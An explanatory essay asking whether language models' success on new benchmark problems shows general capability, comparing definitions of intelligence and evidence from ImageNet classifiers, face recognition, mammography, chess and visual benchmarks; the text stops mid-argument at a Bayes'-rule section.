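# Does a language model's success on new benchmark problems show general capability?

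## What is being asked, and what do the terms mean?

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, general capability is the ability of one system to do many different tasks well, including tasks nobody prepared it for. Researchers disagree about how much of it today's language models have. Part of the disagreement is about how much they can infer from one impressive result about the same system's ability to do other tasks.

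In July 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, released a model called GPT-5.6 Sol, along with a proof the model had found of the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture is that any network of points and connecting lines has a set of loops that covers every line exactly twice, provided that no single line is the only connection between two parts of the network. Mathematicians had struggled with this for more than half a century. Howlett (2026), in *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, quotes the Princeton mathematician Noga Alon, who found the proof surprisingly short. An older result is a program that identifies a dog's breed from a photograph more reliably than people do.

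Neither fact settles whether the system is generally capable. If the dog program is shown a cat, it will name a dog breed, because it can only choose among dog breeds. The proof is a far greater achievement, but it is still one piece of mathematics. Someone who knew only about the proof could not tell whether GPT-5.6 Sol can draft a contract or notice that a customer is angry. In practice people do know more, because the model is publicly available, but they learned it by trying the model on other tasks.

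GPT-5.6 Sol is a language model, a neural network that has learned to predict text. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a vast number of values adjusted during training. Developers usually train a language model further to follow instructions and to reason, and many language models now also take in images and use tools. The dog program is a narrow model, built and trained for one kind of task. It is a classifier, a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of categories. Researchers compare both kinds of model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) credits benchmarks with much of the field's progress because they are inexpensive to run, the same for everyone and easy to repeat.

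### What would make a system general?

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, take intelligence to be the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments, and they turn this into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, meaning anything that receives observations and chooses actions. Each $\mu$ is an environment, meaning anything that responds to the agent's actions with new observations and a reward, such as a game or a puzzle. The set $E$ contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected total reward in $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the weight. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of about a thousandth, and one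 that needs 1,000 bits has a weight of less than $10^{-300}$. Simple environments therefore dominate the sum, but it includes infinitely many environments, and an agent does well only by coping with a great variety of them.

Legg and Hutter illustrate this by comparing Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, with a crude learner that keeps a table of which rewards followed which actions, repeats the best action nine times out of ten, and otherwise acts at random. The crude learner would be hopeless at chess, but it scores higher overall because it picks up simple regularities almost anywhere. Deep Blue earns a high score in a single complicated environment and fails to exploit even trivial patterns in the others. The definition is clear, but we can't use it directly as a test because no program can compute $K$ exactly, so we can't calculate a language model's exact value of $\Upsilon$.

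Chollet objects to measuring intelligence by skill, because a developer can reach any level of skill at a given task with enough training data or enough knowledge built in by hand. He instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much practice it had, and how far the new situations differ from the old ones. By this definition, if two systems begin with the same knowledge and get the same practice at tasks that neither knew in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

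On Chollet's view, skill at any task does not demonstrate intelligence unless the task is itself to acquire skills across a broad range. He explains that this feels wrong because, with people, it is usually safe to infer general intelligence from one hard skill. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it brilliantly must have learned it with a general ability that they could also have used to learn many other things. A program may have acquired the skill in another way, in which case the skill reflects the programmers' general ability, not the program's.

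In Chollet's formal scheme, a learning system produces "skill programs". A trained dog classifier is a skill program that has finished learning. It can classify photographs it has never seen, but only within that one task. Chollet calls this local generalization. A trained language model fits the scheme less neatly. It is also the result of training, but it can often learn a small new task from a few examples in its prompt, so it is both a skill program and, to some extent, a learning system.

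In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) grade systems on what they can do, regardless of how they acquired the skill. They use AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. Their scheme covers performance, which is how well a system does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill, and generality, which is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level. The performance levels are "Emerging" (equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better), "Competent" (at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults), "Expert" (at least the 90th), "Exceptional" (at least the 99th) and "Superhuman" (better than everyone). AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is rated Superhuman but narrow. ChatGPT, as of September 2023, is rated general but only Emerging.

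Morris and colleagues assign a level to a general system only if it reaches that level on most cognitive tasks, and they include the ability to learn new tasks among the prerequisites. Their view is therefore closer to Chollet's than the contrast between doing and learning suggests, but unlike him, they do not discount a skill for the amount of training behind it.

Their grid has weaknesses too. It has only two columns for breadth, narrow and general, although breadth comes in degrees. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose five levels of generality instead. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and tests, records the same criticism. Someone also has to choose the tasks, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims about AGI, points out that there is no settled procedure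 for changing the levels or the choice of benchmarks over time.

A later Google DeepMind paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), divides cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning, learning and social cognition. It proposes testing a system on unpublished tasks for each faculty and reporting the share of a human sample that the system outperforms. In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues judged existing benchmarks insufficient for this, with large gaps in attention, learning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and social cognition. Their human sample consists of adults with at least an upper secondary education, whereas Morris and colleagues compare a system with people who have the skill in question. A model could therefore outperform nearly everyone in the first group at mathematics but be only average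 among mathematicians.

Some systems pass under one definition and fail under another. The crude table-keeper scores higher than Deep Blue on Legg and Hutter's measure, but it would rate very low with Morris and colleagues, who care about tasks that people value. A bright child who learns fast but can do little would rate high on Chollet's definition and low on present performance. An office system that matches the median professional at most things, but has to practise a new job a million times to learn it, might well count as Competent AGI, though Chollet would call it an inefficient learner. Legg and Hutter suspect that even the human brain, which evolved to handle input from human senses, might not score very high on their measure.

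Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, go further and deny that humans are general at all. They argue that Magnus Carlsen, the best human chess player, is still poor at chess by the standard of an ordinary computer program, and that people seem general to themselves because they cannot see their blind spots. They quote the reply of Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time and memory, and they answer that real brains have neither. They seem right about that, but it matters less than they suppose, because it rules out generality only as an all-or-nothing property. One system could still do more kinds of things than another. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a 2024 forum post whose findings about particular models are out of date, already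 treated generality as a matter of degree, and noted that people are helpless at seven-dimensional noughts and crosses without long training or tools.

A definition that keeps the matter of degree and drops the metaphysics comes from Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*. Let $Q$ be a distribution over tasks, and let $f_M(t)$ be the score of model $M$ on task $t$, between 0 and 1. The generality of the model is then its average score over tasks from $Q$:

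$$E_G(M) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}\,[f_M(t)]$$

The question doesn't require a hidden quantity called intelligence or a fixed list of tasks that represents all others. Dhar and colleagues imagine an engineer who builds a robot to play handball and badminton because those sports are on the list, but the robot then fails at polo.

They also note that two models with the same average may fail in different places, one on the hardest tasks and the other on trivial ones. They therefore add a second measure, which rises as a model's successes bunch together along the scale of difficulty. A system that manages only the very easiest tasks would get a top score on this measure, so the measure has to be read alongside the average. Both measures depend on $Q$, so people who disagree about which tasks belong in it will disagree about how general a model is, even when they accept every score.

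By any of these definitions, a theorem or a dog breed is one term in a very long sum.

### What does "fuzzy" mean?

Describing the language model as good at exact reasoning and the classifier as good at fuzzy perception is imprecise, because "fuzzy" covers several properties that do not always occur together.

One question is whether anybody can define the concept by a rule. Kennel clubs' breed standards distinguish a Norwich terrier from a Norfolk terrier mainly by its upright ears, but nobody can define an ear in terms of pixel brightness. Chollet quotes a 1958 remark by Friedberg, who saw two ways to make a machine translate languages or practise a profession. People could make the activity into a science exact enough that they could tell the machine what to do, or they could build a machine that manages "without being told precisely how". People build classifiers the second way, by supplying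 labelled examples instead of a rule. Language models were also built the second way. The rules of logic determine whether a finished proof is valid, but they are of little help in finding one.

Tasks also differ in how precisely they are specified. The statement of a precisely specified task determines what counts as a correct answer. A loosely specified task, such as a manager's request for "a better plan for the spring", has no written standard of success, so people have to judge the result. The formal definitions of intelligence tend to leave out this difficulty. Every environment in Legg and Hutter's sum comes with a reward, and every task in Chollet's scheme comes with a scoring function, so somebody has already decided what success is. Morris and colleagues, however, ask for tasks that people value, even if that means giving up measures that are easy to automate.

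A verifiable task is one whose answers can be checked reliably and with little effort, usually by a program. The clearest example in mathematics is Lean, a language for writing proofs so explicitly that software can confirm each step. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), which presented a large batch of results from an unreleased model, came with Lean versions of proofs. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) adds that experts had not reviewed all of the work, and that an independent advisory group said mathematicians would need time to understand it and fit it into what they already know. Even in mathematics, whether a theorem was worth proving is a loosely specified question that checking the proof does not settle.

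The table lists the three properties for four tasks. The second task, ImageNet, is a benchmark of photographs in a thousand categories, more than a hundred of which are dog breeds.

| Task | Can anyone define the concept by a rule? | Does the task statement fix the goal? | Is an answer cheap to check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a given statement in a formal language | Yes: the rules of inference are explicit | Yes | Yes: a program checks every step |
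| Classifying ImageNet photographs | No | Yes: choose from a fixed list of labels | Yes: compare the answer with the stored label |
| Fixing a software bug, with tests | In part: the tests capture some of what "working" means | Mostly: the tests must pass, though users may expect more | Yes, as far as the tests go |
| Judging a research proposal | No | No: "promising" is open to interpretation | No: it takes experts, who may disagree, or years of waiting |

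The "yes" under "cheap checking" means something different in each of the first three rows. Lean can check a proof that nobody has seen before. An ImageNet answer is quick to check only because people labelled the photograph beforehand; a new photograph of a terrier has no label, so someone who knows terriers has to look at it. Tests for a bug fix lie in between, since they run on any new code but cover only what their author thought to test. The research proposal has neither a checker nor an answer list. Burnell and colleagues describe the same obstacle with creativity, finding that judgements of quality are highly subjective and vary from field to field.

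The ImageNet row shows why "exact reasoning against fuzzy perception" cannot be a single scale. Image classification depends on a concept nobody can define, as judging proposals does, but it has fixed answers and exact scoring, as formal proof does. A classifier that identifies dog breeds better than people do is therefore good evidence that a machine can acquire such a concept, given a closed list of answers and many labelled examples. Neither that classifier nor a proof that Lean accepts is evidence that a machine could decide what a good answer would be where the task leaves that open.

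## What do narrow models that beat people at perception show?

A dog classifier learns from labelled photographs, not from a rule, so any claim that it "outperforms humans" depends on which photographs its builders used and who labelled them.

### How a classifier learns a concept nobody can define

Most of the evidence comes from ImageNet. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the full collection has over 14 million images in more than 20,000 categories, and the benchmark is a subset of a thousand categories with about 1.2 million training photographs. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) explains that ImageNet's makers filled a category by searching the photo-sharing site Flickr for several related terms, then paying online workers to pick out the images that showed the category. The dog labels are unusually good, according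 to *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020), because they come from Flickr captions that the dog's owner often wrote.

Training starts with a neural network whose adjustable values are more or less random. It takes in the pixels of a photograph $x$ and puts out 1,000 numbers, one for each label, which add up to 1 and work as probabilities. A formula called the loss then measures how bad that output was. The usual choice for classifiers is

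$$\ell(x, y) = -\log p(y \mid x)$$

where $y$ is the stored label and $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability the network gave it. If the network gave the stored label a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. If it gave 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. The training program works out how the loss would change if each adjustable value went up or down slightly, shifts all of them a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and goes on to the next batch of photographs. After many passes through the collection, the network can tell a Norwich terrier from a Norfolk terrier by some internal calculation that nobody designed.

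The loss doesn't require a model to use features of the dog itself. If most training photographs of one breed had a lawn in the background, using the lawn to identify the breed would lower the loss, just as using the ears would. A shortcut is a feature like the lawn that predicts the right answer in the training data but isn't what the task is about.

The fixed list of labels also causes mistakes. ImageNet has no chinchilla category, for example, and in *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) report that their network labeled a photograph of a chinchilla as a hamster.

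To find out how well the network has learned, researchers run it on photographs that they kept out of training, and count the mistakes:

$$L_S(f) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{(x,y) \in S} \mathbb{I}[f(x) \neq y]$$

Here $S$ is the test set, $f(x)$ is the network's answer, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Researchers want to know the error over every photograph that the same process could have produced, written $L_{\mathcal{D}}(f)$, where $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution the photographs come from. As Recht and colleagues point out, almost all empirical work in machine learning assumes that a low error on $S$ means a low error on further examples from $\mathcal{D}$. The assumption does not cover photographs from other distributions.

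### How the networks passed the human figure

ImageNet's organisers ran a yearly competition from 2010 and scored entries by top-5 error, which counts an answer as right if the stored label is among the network's five guesses. This scoring is sometimes generous. ImageNet has five categories of turtle, as Shankar and colleagues note, so a network that recognises a turtle can guess all five and be certain of being marked right. The winning error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won, and to 6.7% in 2014, when Google's GoogLeNet won.

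To measure human error for comparison, Russakovsky and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, built a web page that showed a test photograph next to the list of 1,000 categories, each with 13 example pictures. People without training did badly, mainly because they didn't know which categories existed, so the comparison relied on two annotators who practised first. One practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 test images at about one a minute. This annotator's top-5 error was 5.1%, compared with 6.8% for GoogLeNet on the same images. The other practised on 100 images, then labelled 258 test images with an error of 12.0%.

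The well-known human error rate of about 5% is the score of one well-practised person. If the organisers had published the other annotator's score instead, machines would have "surpassed humans" in 2013, when the best entry, which used extra training data, had an error rate of 11.2%.

In February 2015, Kaiming He and colleagues reported in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) that six networks combined had a top-5 error of 4.94%, below the human figure of 5.1%. This came before ResNet, which *Introduction to Computer Vision* credits as the first network to get below the human figure. Taken by itself, the 0.16-point gap was a tie, because the human figure came from 1,500 images and chance alone puts roughly one percentage point of uncertainty on either side of it. ResNet reached 3.57% later that year and the 2017 winner reached 2.25%, after which the organisers retired the classification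 contest.

Kaiming He and colleagues cautioned that their result did not mean machine vision was better than human vision at recognising objects in general, and that machines still made obvious mistakes on everyday objects that people recognise easily. The errors that Russakovsky and colleagues had catalogued a few months earlier support this caution. Confusions between similar species or breeds made up 37% of the annotator's mistakes, against 7% of GoogLeNet's. But 21% of GoogLeNet's mistakes involved small or thin objects, such as an ant on a stem or a quill in someone's hand, and the annotator made no mistakes of that sort. GoogLeNet also had trouble with filtered photos, drawings, statues and plush toys.

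### Faces and mammograms

Face recognition shows even more clearly that the result depends on which people a program is compared with. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* gave people pairs of photographs and asked whether both showed the same person. Seven "super-recognizers", who are exceptionally good at recognising faces, were right 97% of the time. Forensic examiners, who compare faces professionally, were right 90% of the time, and students 82%. With groups this small, the gap between the super-recognizers and the examiners could be due to chance. If a program scored 88% and its makers had tested it only against students, they could truthfully say it outperformed people, though it would trail both of the other groups.

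A second test in the same study simulated the work of passport officers, who use face recognition software to look for identity fraud. The software searches a large collection of faces for likely matches, and a person then decides whether any of them is the applicant. Super-recognizers made the right decision 76% of the time, examiners 69% and students 46%. The accuracy of this kind of screening depends on both the software and the person, so comparing one against the other would not measure it.

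Unlike ImageNet, medical imaging offers right answers that don't come from looking at the picture. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* covered all breast screenings in the Region of Southern Denmark between August 2014 and August 2018 that had follow-up within 24 months. That came to 249,402 screenings and 2,033 cancers. Two radiologists had read each mammogram, and a further decision settled their disagreements. The researchers ran an AI system on the same images and compared it with the first of the two readers.

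The AI system gives each mammogram a score, and scores above a cut-off count as abnormal. When the researchers set the cut-off to match the radiologists' rate of correctly clearing healthy women, the system was comparable to the first readers on every measure of accuracy. It flagged 1,273 of the cancers and they flagged 1,291, but the two sets of cancers were surprisingly different. Of the cancers caught by screening, the system flagged 1,156 and the first readers 1,252. Of the interval cancers, which are found after a woman has had an all-clear, the system flagged 117 and the first readers 39.

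The first of those comparisons favours the radiologists, because a cancer counts as caught by screening only if their own procedure caught it. If the system had spotted a tumour that both readers missed and that caused no trouble during the follow-up, the study would have counted it as a false alarm. The result on interval cancers is harder to dismiss, because those labels come from a later diagnosis and the system found signs of cancer in images that the screening programme had passed as normal.

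Other mammography studies found that AI did better than radiologists in different ways, so "AI beats radiologists" is too coarse a summary of their results. *Screening mammography performance according to breast density*, which studied Asian women, found that an AI system detected about as many cancers as radiologists did but raised fewer false alarms. A review, *Transforming Breast Imaging*, summarises work by Yoon and colleagues in which AI systems found more cancers but also raised more false alarms. These differences may be partly due to where each team set the cut-off for flagging a mammogram, and partly to the women, equipment and radiologists in each study.

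### What happens when the pictures change

All the ImageNet scores so far come from test photographs that were collected in the same way as the training photographs. Recht and colleagues asked how the networks would do on new photographs that were as similar as possible. They collected 10,000 new test images, called ImageNetV2, by going back to Flickr, choosing pictures from a similar period, and giving online workers the original instructions. A difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on is called distribution shift, and this shift was about as mild as anyone could arrange.

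Every network did worse, by 11 to 14 percentage points in most cases. The network that did best on the original images fell from 83% to 72% accuracy with one guess per image, and from 96% to 90% with five. The five-guess drop equals about five years of progress in the field.

An obvious suspicion is that researchers had spent years tuning their networks to the old test set. If so, the newest networks should have suffered most, since they were the product of the most tuning. Recht and colleagues found that the ranking hardly changed and that the relation between old and new accuracy was close to a straight line:

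$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11 \cdot \text{acc}_{\text{orig}} - 20.2\%$$

Because the slope is above 1, networks that did better on the old set lost slightly less on the new one, the opposite of what over-tuning would cause. A likelier explanation is that the new photographs were slightly harder. When the team kept only the easiest candidate images, the scores almost exactly matched the originals.

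Researchers have disagreed about how much of the drop is real. The workers' votes on whether an image shows its label are noisy, so an image can get a good rating by luck. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) collected the votes again, corrected for the resulting bias, and estimated that only 3.6 points of an average 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial part of the drop to photographs that contain several things from the list of labels, where a network may name an object that is present and still be marked wrong.

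Shankar and colleagues had already dealt with that second problem through a year of tedious work. Three of them checked every answer that 72 networks had given on about 40,000 images and marked each as valid or not, so that an image could have several right answers. Then five of the team trained themselves on the 1,000 categories, using a 400-page labelling guide and advice from a dog-show judge. Each labelled 1,000 images from the original set and 1,000 from ImageNetV2, shuffled together. The table gives accuracy in per cent for four of the participants. The last two columns cover only the 590 categories of inanimate objects.

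| Participant | Original, all | ImageNetV2, all | Original, objects | ImageNetV2, objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best network | 95.5 | 89.6 | 95.0 | 89.1 |
| Person A | 91.9 | 91.1 | 97.0 | 96.7 |
| Person C | 96.2 | 96.7 | 99.1 | 99.8 |
| Person D | 95.7 | 94.8 | 98.8 | 98.4 |

Each of the five people scored within one point of the same result on the original and new images. All the networks lost between 5 and 8 points on the new images, even the best one, which had been trained on a billion pictures from Instagram. The new photographs were not harder for people, so difficulty alone does not fully explain the networks' drop. Three of the five people had seen the test images a year earlier while checking the networks' answers, which might have helped them. Person D had not, but still scored slightly higher than the best network on the original images and 5 points higher on the new ones.

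The networks kept improving. In 2022, Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed the supposed mistakes of two large networks and found that nearly half weren't mistakes. For example, one network had labeled a lump of dough that was about to become a bagel as a bagel. After corrections, the two networks scored 97.8% and 98.6%, above the 97.4% of the best person from the earlier study. The better network's lead came from animals, where it scored 98.4% and the person scored 95.4%. The person was still slightly ahead on objects, at 99.0% against 98.8%. The human comparison used only photographs from the original set, so it doesn't show whether these networks would also beat people on ImageNetV2.

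A person who knew the categories would find about 40% of the real mistakes obviously wrong, and some look very much like shortcuts. One network labeled a hammer standing upright outdoors as a shovel. The ten training pictures that the network treated as most similar all showed shovels standing upright outdoors. In another picture, it identified a dishwasher that wasn't there, apparently because the picture showed dirty dishes.

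Geirhos and colleagues reported in 2018 that networks trained on ImageNet generally rely on texture, and that making them rely more on shape improves both their accuracy and their robustness. That would fit GoogLeNet's trouble with drawings and plush toys, which keep an animal's shape but not its fur. Another study by Geirhos and colleagues, described by Vasudevan and colleagues, found that different networks tend to fail on the same images, while the overlap between networks' and people's failures is barely above chance. Two systems can evidently get the same score in rather different ways.

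Shortcuts can do harm in a hospital. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions, trained networks on X-rays from some of them and tested the networks on the others. The networks learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from. Pneumonia was much more common in one hospital's X-rays than in the others', so the hospital was a good clue to the diagnosis, but it would not help tell apart two patients in the same ward.

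A network's performance can drop even between two sets of X-rays from the same hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, trained a network to recognise COVID-19 on X-rays that one institution had collected up to February 2021. Its area under the curve, which is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, was 0.76 on that collection and 0.67 on a second one from the same institution that ran to January 2022. Guessing would give 0.5.

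### Language models that read images

Unlike a classifier, a language model that accepts pictures can answer any question about them, but such models perform worse at perception than specialist models. *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?* (2025) tested GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, and several competitors on standard computer vision tasks, including naming the object in a picture, drawing a box around each object, tracing its exact outline and judging depth. The language models did respectably for systems that weren't built for these tasks, but they trailed the specialist models on all of them.

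Large models can do worse than young children on simple visual tasks. *BabyVision* (2026) is a set of 388 visual puzzles that need almost no language or knowledge. Adults averaged 94.1, while Gemini 3 Pro Preview, then one of the strongest models, scored 49.7, below six-year-old children. The gap was smaller in *KidVis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), another set of simple tasks, on which children of six and seven averaged 95.32 and GPT-5 scored 67.33. The number of objects in a picture seems to matter a good deal. In *The Percept-V Challenge* (Ghosh, Goswami and colleagues, 2025), image-reading models got worse quickly as simple pictures contained more objects.

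Newer models have since replaced all of these. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin et al., 2026) tested eight models, including OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on 2,876 questions about pictures, such as how many eggs three trays can hold. A question was included only if three people answered it independently and all three were right. The models had three tries at each question and needed only one right answer. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score both overall (65.6%) and on questions that involved counting (27.5%). GPT-5.6 Sol, which found the proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, answered 10.7% of the counting questions correctly.

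These percentages deserve the same suspicion as ImageNet's. Su and colleagues removed questions that models already answered reliably, along with any question that one of the three people got wrong. The remaining questions are therefore ones that people can answer and models often can't, and the people's score is guaranteed to be perfect. GPT-6 Astra would correctly answer much more than 65.6% of the easy questions that people ask about pictures in ordinary life. A benchmark that favours models over people would be just as easy to build, using rare dog breeds and early tumours.

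Selection can't explain everything. The models had three attempts at questions that ordinary people answer without special knowledge, and their weakness was concentrated in certain kinds of question. GPT-6 Astra scored 83.4% on telling apart things that look alike but 31.7% on the category that includes counting. GoogLeNet showed a similar pattern in 2014, when it was good at identifying dog breeds but missed an ant on a stem.

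### What "outperforms humans" means

The claim comes down to a comparison of two numbers. Let $h$ be whoever or whatever gives the answers, and let its agreement with the labels be

$$A(h) = \Pr_{(x,y) \sim \mathcal{D}}\,[h(x) = y]$$

A classifier outperforms a person if its $A$ is higher than the person's. The result depends on the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of pictures, on who or what supplied the label $y$, and on which person took the test. The same goes for a language model's score on questions with stored answers.

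Part of the apparent progress on ImageNet came from predicting the quirks of its original labels. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, relabelled ImageNet's photographs by a more careful procedure and found that recent improvements in accuracy were substantially smaller on the new labels than on the old ones. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, found that the way the dataset was collected had introduced biases that the best networks exploit.

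A machine can beat people at matching labels that people wrote, because whoever wrote the label often knew something that the person taking the test did not. The owner knew the dog's breed, and the pathologist had a piece of the tumour. A network that predicts such labels better than a trained observer is using information in the image that the observer missed or couldn't use, which is a real achievement. The Danish interval cancers are the best evidence of this here, because experienced radiologists had looked at the same images.

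People's mistakes on dog breeds are weaker evidence about the limits of human eyesight than they appear. For the annotator with the 5.1% error rate, 24% of mistakes came from not realising that a category existed, and another 5% came from having seen too few examples to learn its range. In those cases the annotator could see the picture well but didn't know enough about the categories to label it. Shankar and colleagues, who gave themselves more examples and months of practice, did 3 to 9 points better than the networks of early 2015 that were said to have overtaken people.

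A higher $A$ on ImageNet's 1,000 object categories is also weak evidence of ability in the rest of perception. People can also count things, follow a line through a tangle, notice what is missing from a room, and recognise a hammer in an unusual place, such as a garden. ImageNet hardly tests the first three abilities, and it tests the last only when its photos happen to show objects in unusual places.

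## Does the success of narrow models weaken the step from benchmark score to general capability?

The usual argument for taking a hard new problem as proof of general capability has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People need general intelligence to solve hard problems that they have not seen before.
2. The language model solves such problems.
3. Therefore the language model has general intelligence.

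The conclusion doesn't follow, because premise 1 is only about people. The argument needs the stronger premise that anything able to solve such problems must have general intelligence. Narrow models are the standard objection to that premise. A vet who recognises a Norwich terrier uses the same mind to run a business and reassure the dog's owner. A classifier may beat the vet at naming breeds, but it can't run a business or reassure an owner.

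A machine can outperform people without having a general mind, even at tasks that people use their general minds to do. Some tasks might still require generality, and finding a new mathematical proof could be one of them.

### What happened with chess

Roitblat (2025) writes in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* that Douglas Hofstadter argued in 1979 that winning at chess would require general intelligence. The programs that later won used a much narrower method. Such a program builds a tree of possible games by listing its legal moves, the opponent's possible replies, its own replies to those, and so on. It estimates how good the positions at the ends of the branches are, then picks the move that leads to the best result if the opponent also plays well.

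Roitblat explains that this works because chess is what the AI pioneer Herbert Simon called a "well-structured" problem. It has a definite test for success, a set of possible positions and a fixed list of moves. In Roitblat's view, the hard part was realising that a program could treat choosing a move as choosing a branch of a tree, and a person had to do that. He compares the program to a runner who drives most of a marathon and walks the last few feet, because people had already done most of the work.

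Mitchell (2021) recalls in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* that people hailed Deep Blue's win over the world chess champion as the first step of an AI revolution. She cites the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who used the term "first-step fallacy" for the assumption that any improvement in a program, however small, is progress along a single path towards general intelligence. His brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

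Chess is a better counterexample than dog breeds, because chess programs constantly encounter positions that no player has ever reached. They handle these positions better than any person, without general intelligence. Like chess, proving a given theorem has explicit rules and a definite test for success.

The comparison has limits, because a chess program is designed only for chess, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol, which proved the cycle double cover conjecture, is a general-purpose language model. Roitblat also doubted that models of this kind could solve problems that need a new insight. One of his examples is working out whether 31 dominoes, each covering two squares, can cover a chequered board of 64 squares with two opposite corners cut off. Trying every arrangement would take a very long time, but the colours of the squares show that it can't be done. A domino always covers one square of each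 colour, and opposite corners have the same colour, so cutting them off leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other.

Roitblat wrote that models could repeat solutions like this one from the web but could not solve an insight problem that had no known answer. The cycle double cover proof makes the second claim look wrong. The proof probably needed insight, because it is short and mathematicians had missed it for half a century.

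### Is it a fallacy to infer intelligence from success?

Roitblat's main objection is that inferring general intelligence from a passed test commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Even if a system with general intelligence would pass the test, something else could have produced the pass. He gives the example of a student whose good mark could come from knowing the answers or only from having the answer key.

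Roitblat gives an example of how passing a test can mislead. In a Bongard problem, a person looks at two sets of six drawings and has to find what all the drawings in one set share and all those in the other lack. The developer Kharagorgiev turned this into a choice between two images, after first training his network on a million pictures made from 24 basic kinds of drawing element. The network did passably, but Kharagorgiev had replaced an open question with a closed one, and Roitblat thinks Kharagorgiev supplied most of the intelligence.

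Roitblat is right that success doesn't logically entail general intelligence, but hardly any inference about causes meets that standard. A doctor who diagnoses measles from a rash also reasons from effect to cause, and the diagnosis is reasonable if measles explains the rash better than the alternatives. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation.

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego reason this way in a 2026 comment in *Nature*, which concludes that current language models already have general intelligence. They write, as quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, that we infer other people's understanding from what they say and do, not by looking inside their heads. No single test decides the matter, they add, but evidence accumulates. This doesn't commit them to calling every impressive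 machine intelligent, and they say that a pocket calculator lacks general intelligence despite its superhuman arithmetic.

In the discussion under that article, the philosopher Tim Maudlin agrees that this is inference to the best explanation, but says the inference must therefore take into account everything we know, including how the system was made. In his example, a shopper can recognise fruit at a glance, unless the shopper knows that many people have been making convincing fakes. He also mentions an old counterexample, a gigantic table that stores a suitable reply to every possible input. It would give all the right answers, but nobody would call it intelligent.

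The table shows that a system can give the right answers without being intelligent, but it is less useful for judging real systems. Maudlin accepts that the table might have to be larger than the visible universe, so nobody needs to consider it as an explanation of what an actual computer does.

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter replying to the *Nature* comment, Vannacci (2026) goes further than Maudlin. He argues that we have a rival explanation for intelligent behaviour in language models, the statistical prediction of text, but none for intelligent behaviour in people. He would want evidence that text prediction can't fully explain what a model does.

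That standard seems impossible for any computer program to meet, because everything a program does can be fully explained by its mechanism. We can also know that training rewarded good predictions without knowing what calculations the trained network uses to make them. In Johnson's article for the University of California, Bergen similarly says that researchers lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

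In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus raise a more useful objection, because it points to differences that tests can detect. They describe an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to answer confidently. Somebody who looked only at the cases of agreement would wrongly expect the models to be as careful as people elsewhere.

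### How much difference do narrow models make?

Bayes' rule shows how the objection works if we treat success as evidence and not as proof. Let $G$ be the hypothesis that a system is general, $N$ the hypothesis that it is specialised, and $S$ its success on a test. Then

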